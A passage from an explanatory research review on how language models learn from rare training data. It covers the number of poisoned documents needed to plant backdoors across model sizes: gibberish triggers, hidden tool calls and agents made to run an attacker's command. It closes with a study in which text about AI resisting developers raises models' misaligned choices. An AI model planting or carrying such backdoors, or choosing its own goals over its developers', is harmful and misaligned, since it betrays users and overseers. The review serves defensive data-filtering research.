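Frequency in these formulas is a share of the training data, so adding unrelated text without adding exposures lowers the rare feature's utility and raises its critical width, just as filtering out some of the exposures does. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found in *Hubble*.

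### Withholding a task and bringing it back

Huang and colleagues tested whether forgetting between exposures limits narrow networks by changing the spacing of a rare task without changing its total frequency. They withheld the task for G steps, then put all the examples the network would have seen in that time into a single batch. The task made up about 0.06% of the data and each batch held 512 examples, so a network saw about 20 rare examples every 64 steps at the shortest gap and nearly 400 every 1,280 steps at the longest. The networks ranged in width from 32 to 256.

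Narrow networks learned some of the rare task each time it appeared but forgot it before it appeared again, while wider networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it. Longer gaps between appearances reduced how much of the task every network had retained at the end of training, but the drop was much steeper for narrow networks. Networks of intermediate width learned the task only when the gaps were short. All the networks saw the same number of rare examples, so the number of exposures could not have predicted which ones would learn the task.

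### The same pattern in language models

Huang and colleagues then pretrained five language models of the OLMo design on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. The models had nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and widths from 64 to 4,096. The researchers inserted two invented tasks into the corpus that ordinary text would not teach. They gave each of 100 randomly chosen tokens a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and must predict a label for whether the first has the lower value. In the addition task, it must predict the token whose value is the sum of the two, with any hundreds dropped. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers held out half from training to test whether a model had learned the rule.

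The tasks appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better and also did better on unseen pairs. On the addition task, only the larger models at the higher frequencies went from memorising the training pairs to learning the rule later in training.

The researchers also plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary text. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of every size followed roughly the same curve. Smaller models reached each point on it later, so at these frequencies size affected only sample efficiency. With one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one by one, and their loss on the task stopped falling while their loss on ordinary text kept falling. Larger models also did better on the task for the same total computation. The earlier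 finding that two small models with equal loss knew almost the same number of facts may therefore hold only for facts that are common enough.

Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of examples, inserting one every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. The total was the same each time, but the models ended with a higher loss on the task when the gaps were long.

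To test for interference, researchers inserted 100 examples of a comparison task every 100 batches and examined the gradients of the neurons most involved in the task. They scored how closely each batch's gradient aligned with the direction that would improve the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, batches containing the task scored 0.08, and the ordinary text in those batches contributed almost nothing (0.00008, give or take 0.02). In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text alone scored 0.10, give or take 0.09. These were mostly chance overlaps that pushed the task neurons one way and then the other, and they outweighed the task's own gradient. Some of the difference arises because wider models have more dimensions, which makes two random directions less likely to overlap.

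These experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for any prediction about the documents that a filter misses. A run of 210 billion tokens is about 50,000 batches, so even the rarest task appeared about 5,000 times, or once every 10 batches. In the earlier example, with 98% recall, one hazardous document gets through per 500,000 documents, or about one every 140 batches. That is 14 times rarer than the rarest task here, although a 1,200-token document gives a model far more to learn from than a single pair. Huang and colleagues chose frequencies to match those of tasks that OLMo models learn from ordinary text, and acknowledge that extremely rare tasks might behave differently. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters.

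### What the linear model leaves out

In the toy model, a network of width N holds exactly N features and drops the rest. Real networks can hold more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Overlapping features interfere slightly with one another, but the benefit outweighs the interference when only a few features are active at once. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a different toy model with adjustable overlap. With little overlap, the loss was the total frequency of the features the network left out, much as in Huang and colleagues' theory. With a lot of overlap, the network represented every feature imperfectly, and the loss fell in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies. The number of features it represented strongly was about half the square of the width,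 or up to 5,000 at width 100.

If language models worked this way throughout, a small model would hold a blurred version of rare material instead of none, and the blur would clear gradually as models grew, with no sharp critical width. Liu, Liu and Gore found strong overlap in four families of open models, with loss falling roughly as 1/width. But they measured the overlap in the final layer, where a model turns its internal state into a prediction for the next token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that this doesn't identify what makes loss fall with size in the rest of the network. The measurement also provides little evidence about forgetting during training, which the OLMo experiments measured. Both accounts could be partly right. Overlap could let a model store more features than its width, while interference could determine which rare ones survive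 long enough to be stored.

Tasks in the toy model also share no features, so learning a common task never helps with a rare one. Hazardous biology, however, has much in common with textbook biology. A model that has learned the textbook material might need only a few new features to learn a dangerous procedure, and could then learn it at a smaller size than the formula for critical width suggests. The invented tasks in the OLMo experiments can't show how large this effect is, because the researchers designed them to be unlike anything else in the corpus.

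## Do larger models need more poisoned documents, or fewer?

The rarest task in Huang and colleagues' language-model experiments still appeared about 5,000 times in training. Data-poisoning experiments test far lower counts. Researchers add a known number of *poisoned documents* to a model's training data to teach it a chosen behaviour, then check whether the model has learned it. The behaviour is usually a *backdoor*, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary text seldom contains the trigger, so the researchers know almost exactly how many exposures the model had. These experiments come closest to measuring n\* in pretraining at very low counts, though a document that a filter misses may teach a model less efficiently than one written for the purpose.

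### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest pretraining experiment of this kind. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean text, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the compute-optimal amount. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents three times,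 for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it can be measured during pretraining, whereas many backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes more random. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

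With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's compute-optimal corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

According to Anthropic's own account of the study, the perplexity curves for the four model sizes overlap with 500 poisoned documents and end at increases of about 355 to 460. With 250, the effect on the 600-million-parameter model is noticeably weaker. Its perplexity starts to rise only about three quarters of the way through training and ends about 240 higher, while perplexity in the two largest models starts to rise at 55% to 60% and reaches increases of 400 to 500. The sharp rise comes after about 150 to 250 poisoned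 documents for the smallest model, 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter model, and just after 100 to 125 for the two largest.

The threshold may drop slightly as models grow from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, with no visible change from 7 to 13 billion. The three document totals alone can't show whether it does, because thresholds of 110 and 240 would both produce failure at 100 documents and success at 250. "Near-constant" here means constant to within a factor of about two.

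### Why the count might stay flat

Going from a small model to a large one changes two things at once. The corpus grows, so more clean text separates one poisoned document from the next. With 250 documents, the gap averaged about 48 million tokens for the smallest model and a billion for the largest. Longer gaps give a model more time to forget, which should raise n\*. But larger models also need fewer exposures and forget less, which should lower it. If each effect follows a power law, then

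n\* ∝ D^a / N^b

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, a is the strength of the dilution and b is the benefit of size. In compute-optimal training D is proportional to N, so n\* grows as N^(a−b). A flat threshold means that a and b are roughly equal.

A flat threshold doesn't show how strongly model size or the amount of clean text affects the number of poisoned documents needed. Suppose that number falls with model size and rises with the amount of clean text, each with an exponent of 0.3. A model ten times larger, trained on the same corpus, would then need half as many poisoned documents, and making the corpus ten times larger would bring the number back to where it started. The threshold would be just as flat if both exponents were zero and neither factor mattered.

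The extra runs on half and twice the usual amount of text provide evidence about a. For both smaller models, the rise came at about the same number of poisoned documents on all three corpora, even though the largest was four times the smallest. So a is probably small, and b must then be small too. Souly and colleagues are similarly cautious, inferring that size makes a model easier to poison only if extra clean text makes it at least slightly harder. Their curves could still hide a moderate effect. If a were 0.3, four times as much text would raise a threshold of 150 poisoned documents to about 225, which is hard to see when the rise itself is spread over 100 documents.

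In Huang and colleagues' toy model, the number of documents needed also stays the same as models grow, under one set of assumptions. If the utilities of common features fall as 1/j², a network ten times as wide can keep material a hundred times as rare. A language model made ten times as wide but no deeper has a hundred times as many parameters, so its compute-optimal corpus is a hundred times larger. A fixed number of documents is a hundred times rarer in that corpus, which is the rarest material the model can keep. If the utilities fell as 1/j, the larger model could keep material only ten times as rare, and the number of documents would have to grow tenfold. Nothing in the toy model favours 1/j² over 1/j, and real models also grow deeper, so the match with the experiment may be a coincidence.

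Souly and colleagues found that, for models trained on compute-optimal amounts of data, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed flat as models grew, though many people had expected it to rise. They did not find that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer documents. An attacker still benefits from scale, because a larger corpus draws on more places where someone could plant 250 documents.

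### Count against share at a single model size

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway checkpoint, with poisoned documents making up between 0.1% and 5% of the text. After a given number of poisoned documents, the model switched language on about the same share of triggered prompts, regardless of how much clean text it had seen in between. When each batch contained more poisoned documents, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, and that packing more poisoned documents into each batch spreads them over fewer updates.

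In another test they started from checkpoints about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through training, and trained each on batches of entirely poisoned documents. With the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches. Nguyen and colleagues had found that random sequences need fewer presentations later in training, but counting whole batches is too coarse to detect a modest effect. Four batches also hold about 4,100 documents, far more than 250. The Pythia runs therefore support the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. They do not show how low that number can go, and they cannot show the effect of model size because they all used one model.

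The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to switch language when the trigger was present. It did so on more than 80% of triggered prompts after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

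Dilution was weak in these runs but not zero. The best-fitting formula for Llama was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset 100 times larger, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The equivalent formula for the Pythia runs doesn't include the amount of clean data at all. Souly and colleagues found these formulas with a program that searches through many possible expressions, and they warn that other expressions would fit the same data.

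The learning rate mattered much more. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest setting, and 20 at a setting 16 times higher. Souly and colleagues saw no difference that large across a 22-fold range of model sizes in pretraining. Two developers training models of the same size could therefore have quite different thresholds for the same behaviour.

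### How long the backdoor lasts

A model can learn a behaviour from a few documents and later lose it. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. In one run with five poisoned batches near the end of training, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Models that had all learned the backdoor almost perfectly lost it at different rates, depending on how the poisoned documents had been distributed. Souly and colleagues did not try to explain the difference because they had only three such cases.

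Order mattered in fine-tuning too. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, 20 were enough for the model to learn the backdoor, but later fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to nearly zero. When they all came at the end, 20 were too few, but at least 100 worked. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

They also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. A backdoor may therefore need many more poisoned documents to survive safety training than to form during pretraining. The difference may be smaller for hazardous knowledge, because training a model to refuse usually leaves the knowledge in its weights.

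### Harder behaviours

Souly and colleagues don't know whether the number of documents needed stays constant above 13 billion parameters, whether more complex behaviours need more documents, or whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. In the compute-optimal corpus of a trillion-parameter model, 250 documents would be about 77 times rarer than in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, while the experiments covered only a 22-fold range.

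Some evidence suggests that harder behaviours need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to issue hidden tool calls (requests to run an outside program). A run counted as successful if the model did so on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The count mattered more than the share here too, but the number needed was roughly ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo had needed to switch language. The models, training set-ups and cut-offs all differ, so the difficulty of the behaviour may explain only part of the gap.

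In the runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor showed it on 2% or fewer of the prompts without the trigger. The clean examples taught most of these models to largely limit the behaviour to prompts with the trigger, but did not stop them from learning it.

### A fixed count and a fixed share

Before Souly and colleagues, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed 0.1% in their pretraining experiments. For a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. Placing that many would be much harder for an attacker than placing 250.

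Whether an experiment fixes the count or the share of poisoned documents can also change the apparent effect of model size. If the share is fixed, a larger model trained on more data sees more poisoned documents, so it can look more susceptible even if n\* is the same at every size. In the earlier example, the larger model could likewise learn from 20 residual documents what the smaller one could not learn from 2.

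| What stays the same as the model grows | What changes besides model size | What the experiment can show |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poisoned documents | The corpus grows and the poisoned share falls | How many documents it takes to affect a larger model |
| Poisoned share of the text | The corpus and the number of poisoned documents both grow | What happens if a constant proportion of the text is bad |
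| Number and share, because every model trains on the same corpus | Nothing | Whether size alone makes a model learn from fewer exposures |

The second row applies to a developer whose filter recall and corpus prevalence are both constant. Only experiments of the third kind isolate b, the benefit of size.

### Same data, larger model

Most of the experiments that give every model the same data use fine-tuning, because it takes much less compute than pretraining. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which Wan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one, the models learned to misclassify negative reviews and other texts as positive. The smallest model did so 40% of the time and the other two nearly always. In the other, the poison was meant to worsen the models' answers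 on unrelated tasks. The two smaller models were about equally susceptible and the largest was less so. The experiments covered only three sizes from a single family and had no error bars, so the results could support either view.

Bowen and colleagues ran a larger test, with 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five passes on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another to be biased against a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. They measured how much of the behaviour each model had learned relative to its score before fine-tuning, and estimated the effect of model size while controlling for the poisoned share and the model family.

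Larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour on all three datasets. After five passes, the effect was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias, but not for insecure code (p = 0.13). The effect was also modest. If the regression uses a natural logarithm, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on a 0-to-1 scale for harmful requests.

In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger models were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, may be unusually easy to poison, or that the way Google trained the family may have protected the larger ones. Without Gemma 2, the effect of size was significant on all three datasets after nearly every pass. But the researchers excluded the family because of its results, so the cleaner trend is weaker evidence than it appears.

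They also point out that better sample efficiency is only one possible explanation. All the models had already been through safety training, which may wear off more easily in larger ones. That would explain the result on harmful requests even if larger models need as many exposures as smaller ones to learn something new.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measures the threshold more directly, though for only two model sizes. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The experiments used 3 to 50 poisoned examples on versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The attack went from failing to working at much lower counts in the larger model. There were three runs at each count up to 15 and only one at each higher count. Like Bowen and colleagues' results, these are consistent with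 a threshold that falls as models grow when the data stay the same. Souly and colleagues see no conflict with their findings, since their larger models also had more clean text to dilute the poison.

### A constant share of a growing corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to the situation of a developer whose filter has constant recall. The researchers pretrained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poisoned text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens and favoured one company or product over a competitor, without a trigger. The score was how often a model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the promoted name. Models trained without poison scored between 52% and 55%.

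At a share of 0.1%, the poison raised the score by about 19 to 21 points at every size. At 0.001% it added 3.0 points for the smallest model and 11.2 for the largest, with a steady climb in between. Larger models therefore seem more susceptible when poison is rare and equally susceptible when it is common. Most of that pattern disappears when the runs are arranged by the number of poisoned tokens, which is the share multiplied by the size of the corpus:

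| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poisoned share | Rise in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

Two models that differ elevenfold in size show about the same effect when they have seen about the same number of poisoned tokens. This matches the flat threshold that Souly and colleagues found, but for a different behaviour and smaller models. The match is imperfect, since the 150-million-parameter model gained 16.0 points from 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained only 11.2 from 520,000. Still, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect far better than model size does. The larger models seem more vulnerable at a poisoning rate of 0.001% mostly because they saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens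 as the smallest.

Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and found the opposite trend. Larger models had learned the preference just as well but lost more of it. At the 0.1% share, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general damage instead of a particular behaviour. They corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

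Δ = C ε^a

with both C and a larger for larger models (this a is unrelated to the dilution exponent above). A larger C means more damage when much of the text is corrupt, but a larger exponent means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. At a small enough share, the larger model would suffer less than the smaller one. Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares than most backdoor experiments, and a model can predict ordinary text perfectly well after learning one dangerous thing. Their law therefore can't show how many exposures that takes.

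### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complex behaviour, in which a command-line agent runs an attacker's command whenever a trigger appears. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put each model through a full course of clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They tested two designs of poisoned document and two triggers, one a rare string and the other able to occur in ordinary requests. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three runs.

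| Design and trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger design, ordinary trigger | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Stronger design, rare trigger | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Weaker design, ordinary trigger | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Weaker design, rare trigger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every model was trained on the same poisoned data, so the first row is strong evidence that size matters for this behaviour. Results varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion model, but all three 4-billion runs scored higher than all three 1.7-billion runs. On a single attempt, the three sizes produced the command 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of the time.

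The experiment can't show whether the larger models learned the behaviour from fewer exposures or only retained it better. Straight after pretraining, before the models had learned the conversation format, success rates were low and did not rise steadily with size. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining the rare association through later training. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for brand preferences. The difference may be because ordinary fine-tuning often involves general preferences but almost never a particular trigger, though neither experiment tests this.

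The main experiment used about 500,000 short poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller numbers, training each model on its own roughly compute-optimal corpus. With 250 documents, the success rate after all training was zero at every model size. With 2,500, it was at most 0.1% in the two smaller models. With 50,000 and the rare trigger, it was 0.6% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 20.8% in the 1.7-billion one. That 20.8% is higher than any rare-trigger result for the 1.7-billion model in the main experiment, which used about ten times as many documents, so these single runs are too noisy to locate a threshold. They do show that 250 documents are not enough for a harder behaviour that has to survive fine-tuning.

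Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall to stop such attacks, but their own results are less discouraging. In a single 4-billion-parameter run with the rare trigger, cutting the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.01%, as a filter with 90% recall would, lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%, a difference they attribute to noise. The ordinary trigger worked far better than the rare one at 0.1%, and they did not test it at these intermediate shares in the 4-billion-parameter model.

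The largest model in these pretraining experiments was Souly and colleagues', with 13 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion and Hu and colleagues at 4 billion. Bowen and colleagues poisoned 72-billion-parameter models, but only after pretraining. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, the largest and most capable, to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but could not afford to test this.

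## Do documents a filter misses teach a model as efficiently as poisoned ones?

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, models of every size need the same number of documents to learn it. A filter with constant recall misses more documents in the larger corpora used to train larger models, so above some model size it would miss enough to teach the model. In the earlier example, with 98% recall and one hazardous document in 10,000, the filter would miss 250 documents in the compute-optimal corpus of a model with about 7.5 billion parameters. Any larger model would need a filter with higher recall.

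This argument assumes that a missed document teaches a model as much as a poisoned one. It may teach less, because missed documents usually don't all repeat the same thing. It may also teach more, because missed documents often cover subjects the model partly knows from the rest of its training, while a poisoned trigger does not.

### One lesson or many

In the gibberish experiment, every poisoned document taught the model the same response to the same trigger. The trigger hardly ever appeared in the rest of the corpus, so the other documents didn't teach a different response.

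Hazardous documents on the web have many authors, who write for different readers. One page might give the background to a procedure, another might describe a single step, and another might be only a news story about someone who tried it. If a procedure consists of ten facts and a model needs ten exposures to learn each one, ten documents that each describe the whole procedure are enough. If each document states only one of the facts, picked at random, the model needs about 150 documents for a 50% chance of seeing every fact at least ten times, and it still has to combine them.

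Authors also contradict each other. If one rye bread recipe gives an oven temperature of 180 degrees and another gives 230, a model trained on both gets only one example of each answer.

Variety among the missed documents can also help a model learn. In the continual learning experiments described earlier, models could apply a fact better after training on varied restatements than on one repeated sentence. Much of what a procedure requires may also be in text that the developer wants to keep. If a procedure requires ten facts and textbooks already teach eight, the missed documents have to supply only two.

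### When the misses cluster

Recall is an average over all the hazardous documents, so it doesn't show which ones the filter missed. Suppose that 1,000 hazardous documents cover 20 subtopics, with 50 documents on each, and that a filter removes 980 of them. The 20 it misses might be one from each subtopic, or they might all be about the same subtopic, on which the filter's recall is only 60%. Overall recall is 98% in both cases, but a model that must see 10 documents on a subtopic to learn it would learn one only in the second case.

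Clusters like this can arise from the way developers build classifiers. To label medical words for training theirs, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. They picked out 600 features that seemed medical, then labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it stood next to such a word and activated one. If none of the 600 features responds to some branch of medicine, the labels will miss it and the classifier may learn to miss it too. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their labels contain systematic errors and that features from a small model may not be varied enough to label harder subjects. They also simulated worse classifiers by flipping labels at random, but this spreads the errors over all subtopics, so it can't reproduce a gap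 in one.

Text that filters miss is often clustered in real corpora. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector over six corpora used to train English models. One of them, a collection of news articles, contained about 42.5 million tokens of Albanian, more than of any other foreign language. The detector found fewer than 30,000 Albanian tokens in the other five combined, although it covered only about 14% of the largest, C4. It found 4.1 million tokens of Korean in the part of C4 they checked, but only 8,000 in the news articles. Blevins and Zettlemoyer don't explain the Albanian, but a few news sites could account for it.

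Gaber and colleagues found that an exposure in one language helps a model little in another. If all the hazardous documents that a filter misses are in one language, the model may therefore be able to use them only in that language. This gives limited protection, because a user can ask in that language.

### French in an English corpus

GPT-2 learned some French from text that its developers had tried to leave out. For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues collected 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and removed the pages that were not in English. Some of the remaining pages quoted a French phrase and translated it. Radford and colleagues put the amount of such material at only about 10 megabytes, or 0.025% of the text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer similarly estimated that a public imitation of the corpus contains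 2.5 million tokens of French, about six times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents combined.

Radford and colleagues trained four models on this corpus, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them without further training on several tasks, including translating French into English. Performance across the tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. All four models had the same data, so the larger ones did more with the same French. They may not have learned more French, however, because translating into English also depends on writing good English, which larger models do better.

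Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured what other English models had learned from leftover text. Google trained T5 on C4, a corpus whose makers had used a classifier to exclude foreign languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimated that about 406 million non-English tokens remained, or 0.22% of the corpus. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify parts of speech in other languages from T5's internal representations. It labelled 95.1% of Portuguese words correctly, compared with 94.1% for mBERT, which Google had deliberately trained on many languages. This second classifier learned from labelled Portuguese examples, so it supplied some of the knowledge itself.

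RoBERTa, another English model, did much better than T5 across languages on average, although its corpus had only about 222 million non-English tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer think two differences contributed. Non-English tokens made up a larger share of RoBERTa's corpus, at 0.78%, and T5 replaces many foreign characters with a placeholder, while RoBERTa doesn't. The first difference might suggest that the share of leftover text matters more than the amount, contrary to the poisoning results, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the second. The researchers didn't retrain any model without the foreign text, so they could only show that performance in a language tended to rise with the amount of that language in the corpus.

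### Removing accidental translations at two model sizes

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, can translate even though its developers didn't deliberately include translations in its training data. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports that the data contained more than 30 million sentences paired with their translations, in 44 languages. About 0.34% of the passages contained at least one such pair.

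To measure how useful the pairs were, they trained separate translation systems only on French and English pairs and scored them in BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. The system trained on 3.3 million of PaLM's accidental pairs scored 37.3, and the one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research dataset scored 38.1. With 1.5 million pairs, the accidental ones did better, by 38.4 to 36.5. The accidental pairs were therefore about as useful for teaching translation as pairs that researchers had collected for the purpose. The search kept only sentences that matched closely, which gave the accidental pairs somewhat of an advantage.

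Briakou and colleagues then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens each. They made four versions of the corpus, removing progressively more of the foreign text and replacing it with text of the remaining kinds. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt.

| Text removed | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
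|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Passages with translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All detected bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All detected non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translation pairs made up only 0.5% of the corpus, but training without them cut the smaller model's score by 59% and the larger model's by 7.5%. Even when Briakou and colleagues removed all the text they detected as non-English, the larger model translated better than the smaller model trained on the full corpus. They also tested prompts with five examples, but the published scores for the last two versions are identical for every model size and language group, which is probably an error.

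They suggest that larger models make better use of the foreign text their detector missed. But the larger model's remaining ability was limited to languages in the Latin alphabet, so it may also have relied on those languages' similarity to English. Without a count of the leftover text, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Translation out of English followed a different pattern. For eleven languages with a moderate amount of training text, including Russian, Korean and Arabic, Briakou and colleagues gave the models five examples and scored their translations with chrF, which compares characters instead of words. Removing all detected non-English text cut the larger model's score from 26.5 to 4.9 and the smaller model's from 11.3 to 3.2. The larger model lost more in both points and proportion. A model can infer much of a French sentence's meaning because many French words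 look like English ones, but it has no comparable way to infer how to write Korean.

### Text about AI systems that misbehave

Developers may also want to filter text because of how it affects a model's behaviour. The web has many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on them might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant, and then behave that way when acting as one.

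Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most writing about AI and negative portrayals of other non-human minds. They replaced the removed text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with repeats of what remained. The other two models trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

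The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, write all the questions from texts on AI safety. They also generated synthetic documents about the same situations for the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' intentions.

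| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. But this experiment used far more text than the gibberish experiment. The researchers added about 2,780 documents about misbehaviour for each article question, more than seven million in all. These raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook ones. The unfiltered corpus may already have contained so much of this material that adding more made little difference. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't show that the model preferred it.

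Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It reduced the rate to 9% even though the unfiltered text still contained everything a filter would have removed. When Tice and colleagues did both, the results were about the same as with the good examples alone, so improving the filter's recall would probably have made little difference.

After all four models had the same fine-tuning, the one exposed to extra stories of misbehaviour chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier to train away.

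Tice and colleagues trained only one model size and one model per condition because each model took about 20,000 hours of computation on a high-end chip. Their results therefore can't show whether larger models are more easily influenced by this kind of text. They list this as an open question, along with whether a fixed quantity of text would be enough to influence models of every size.

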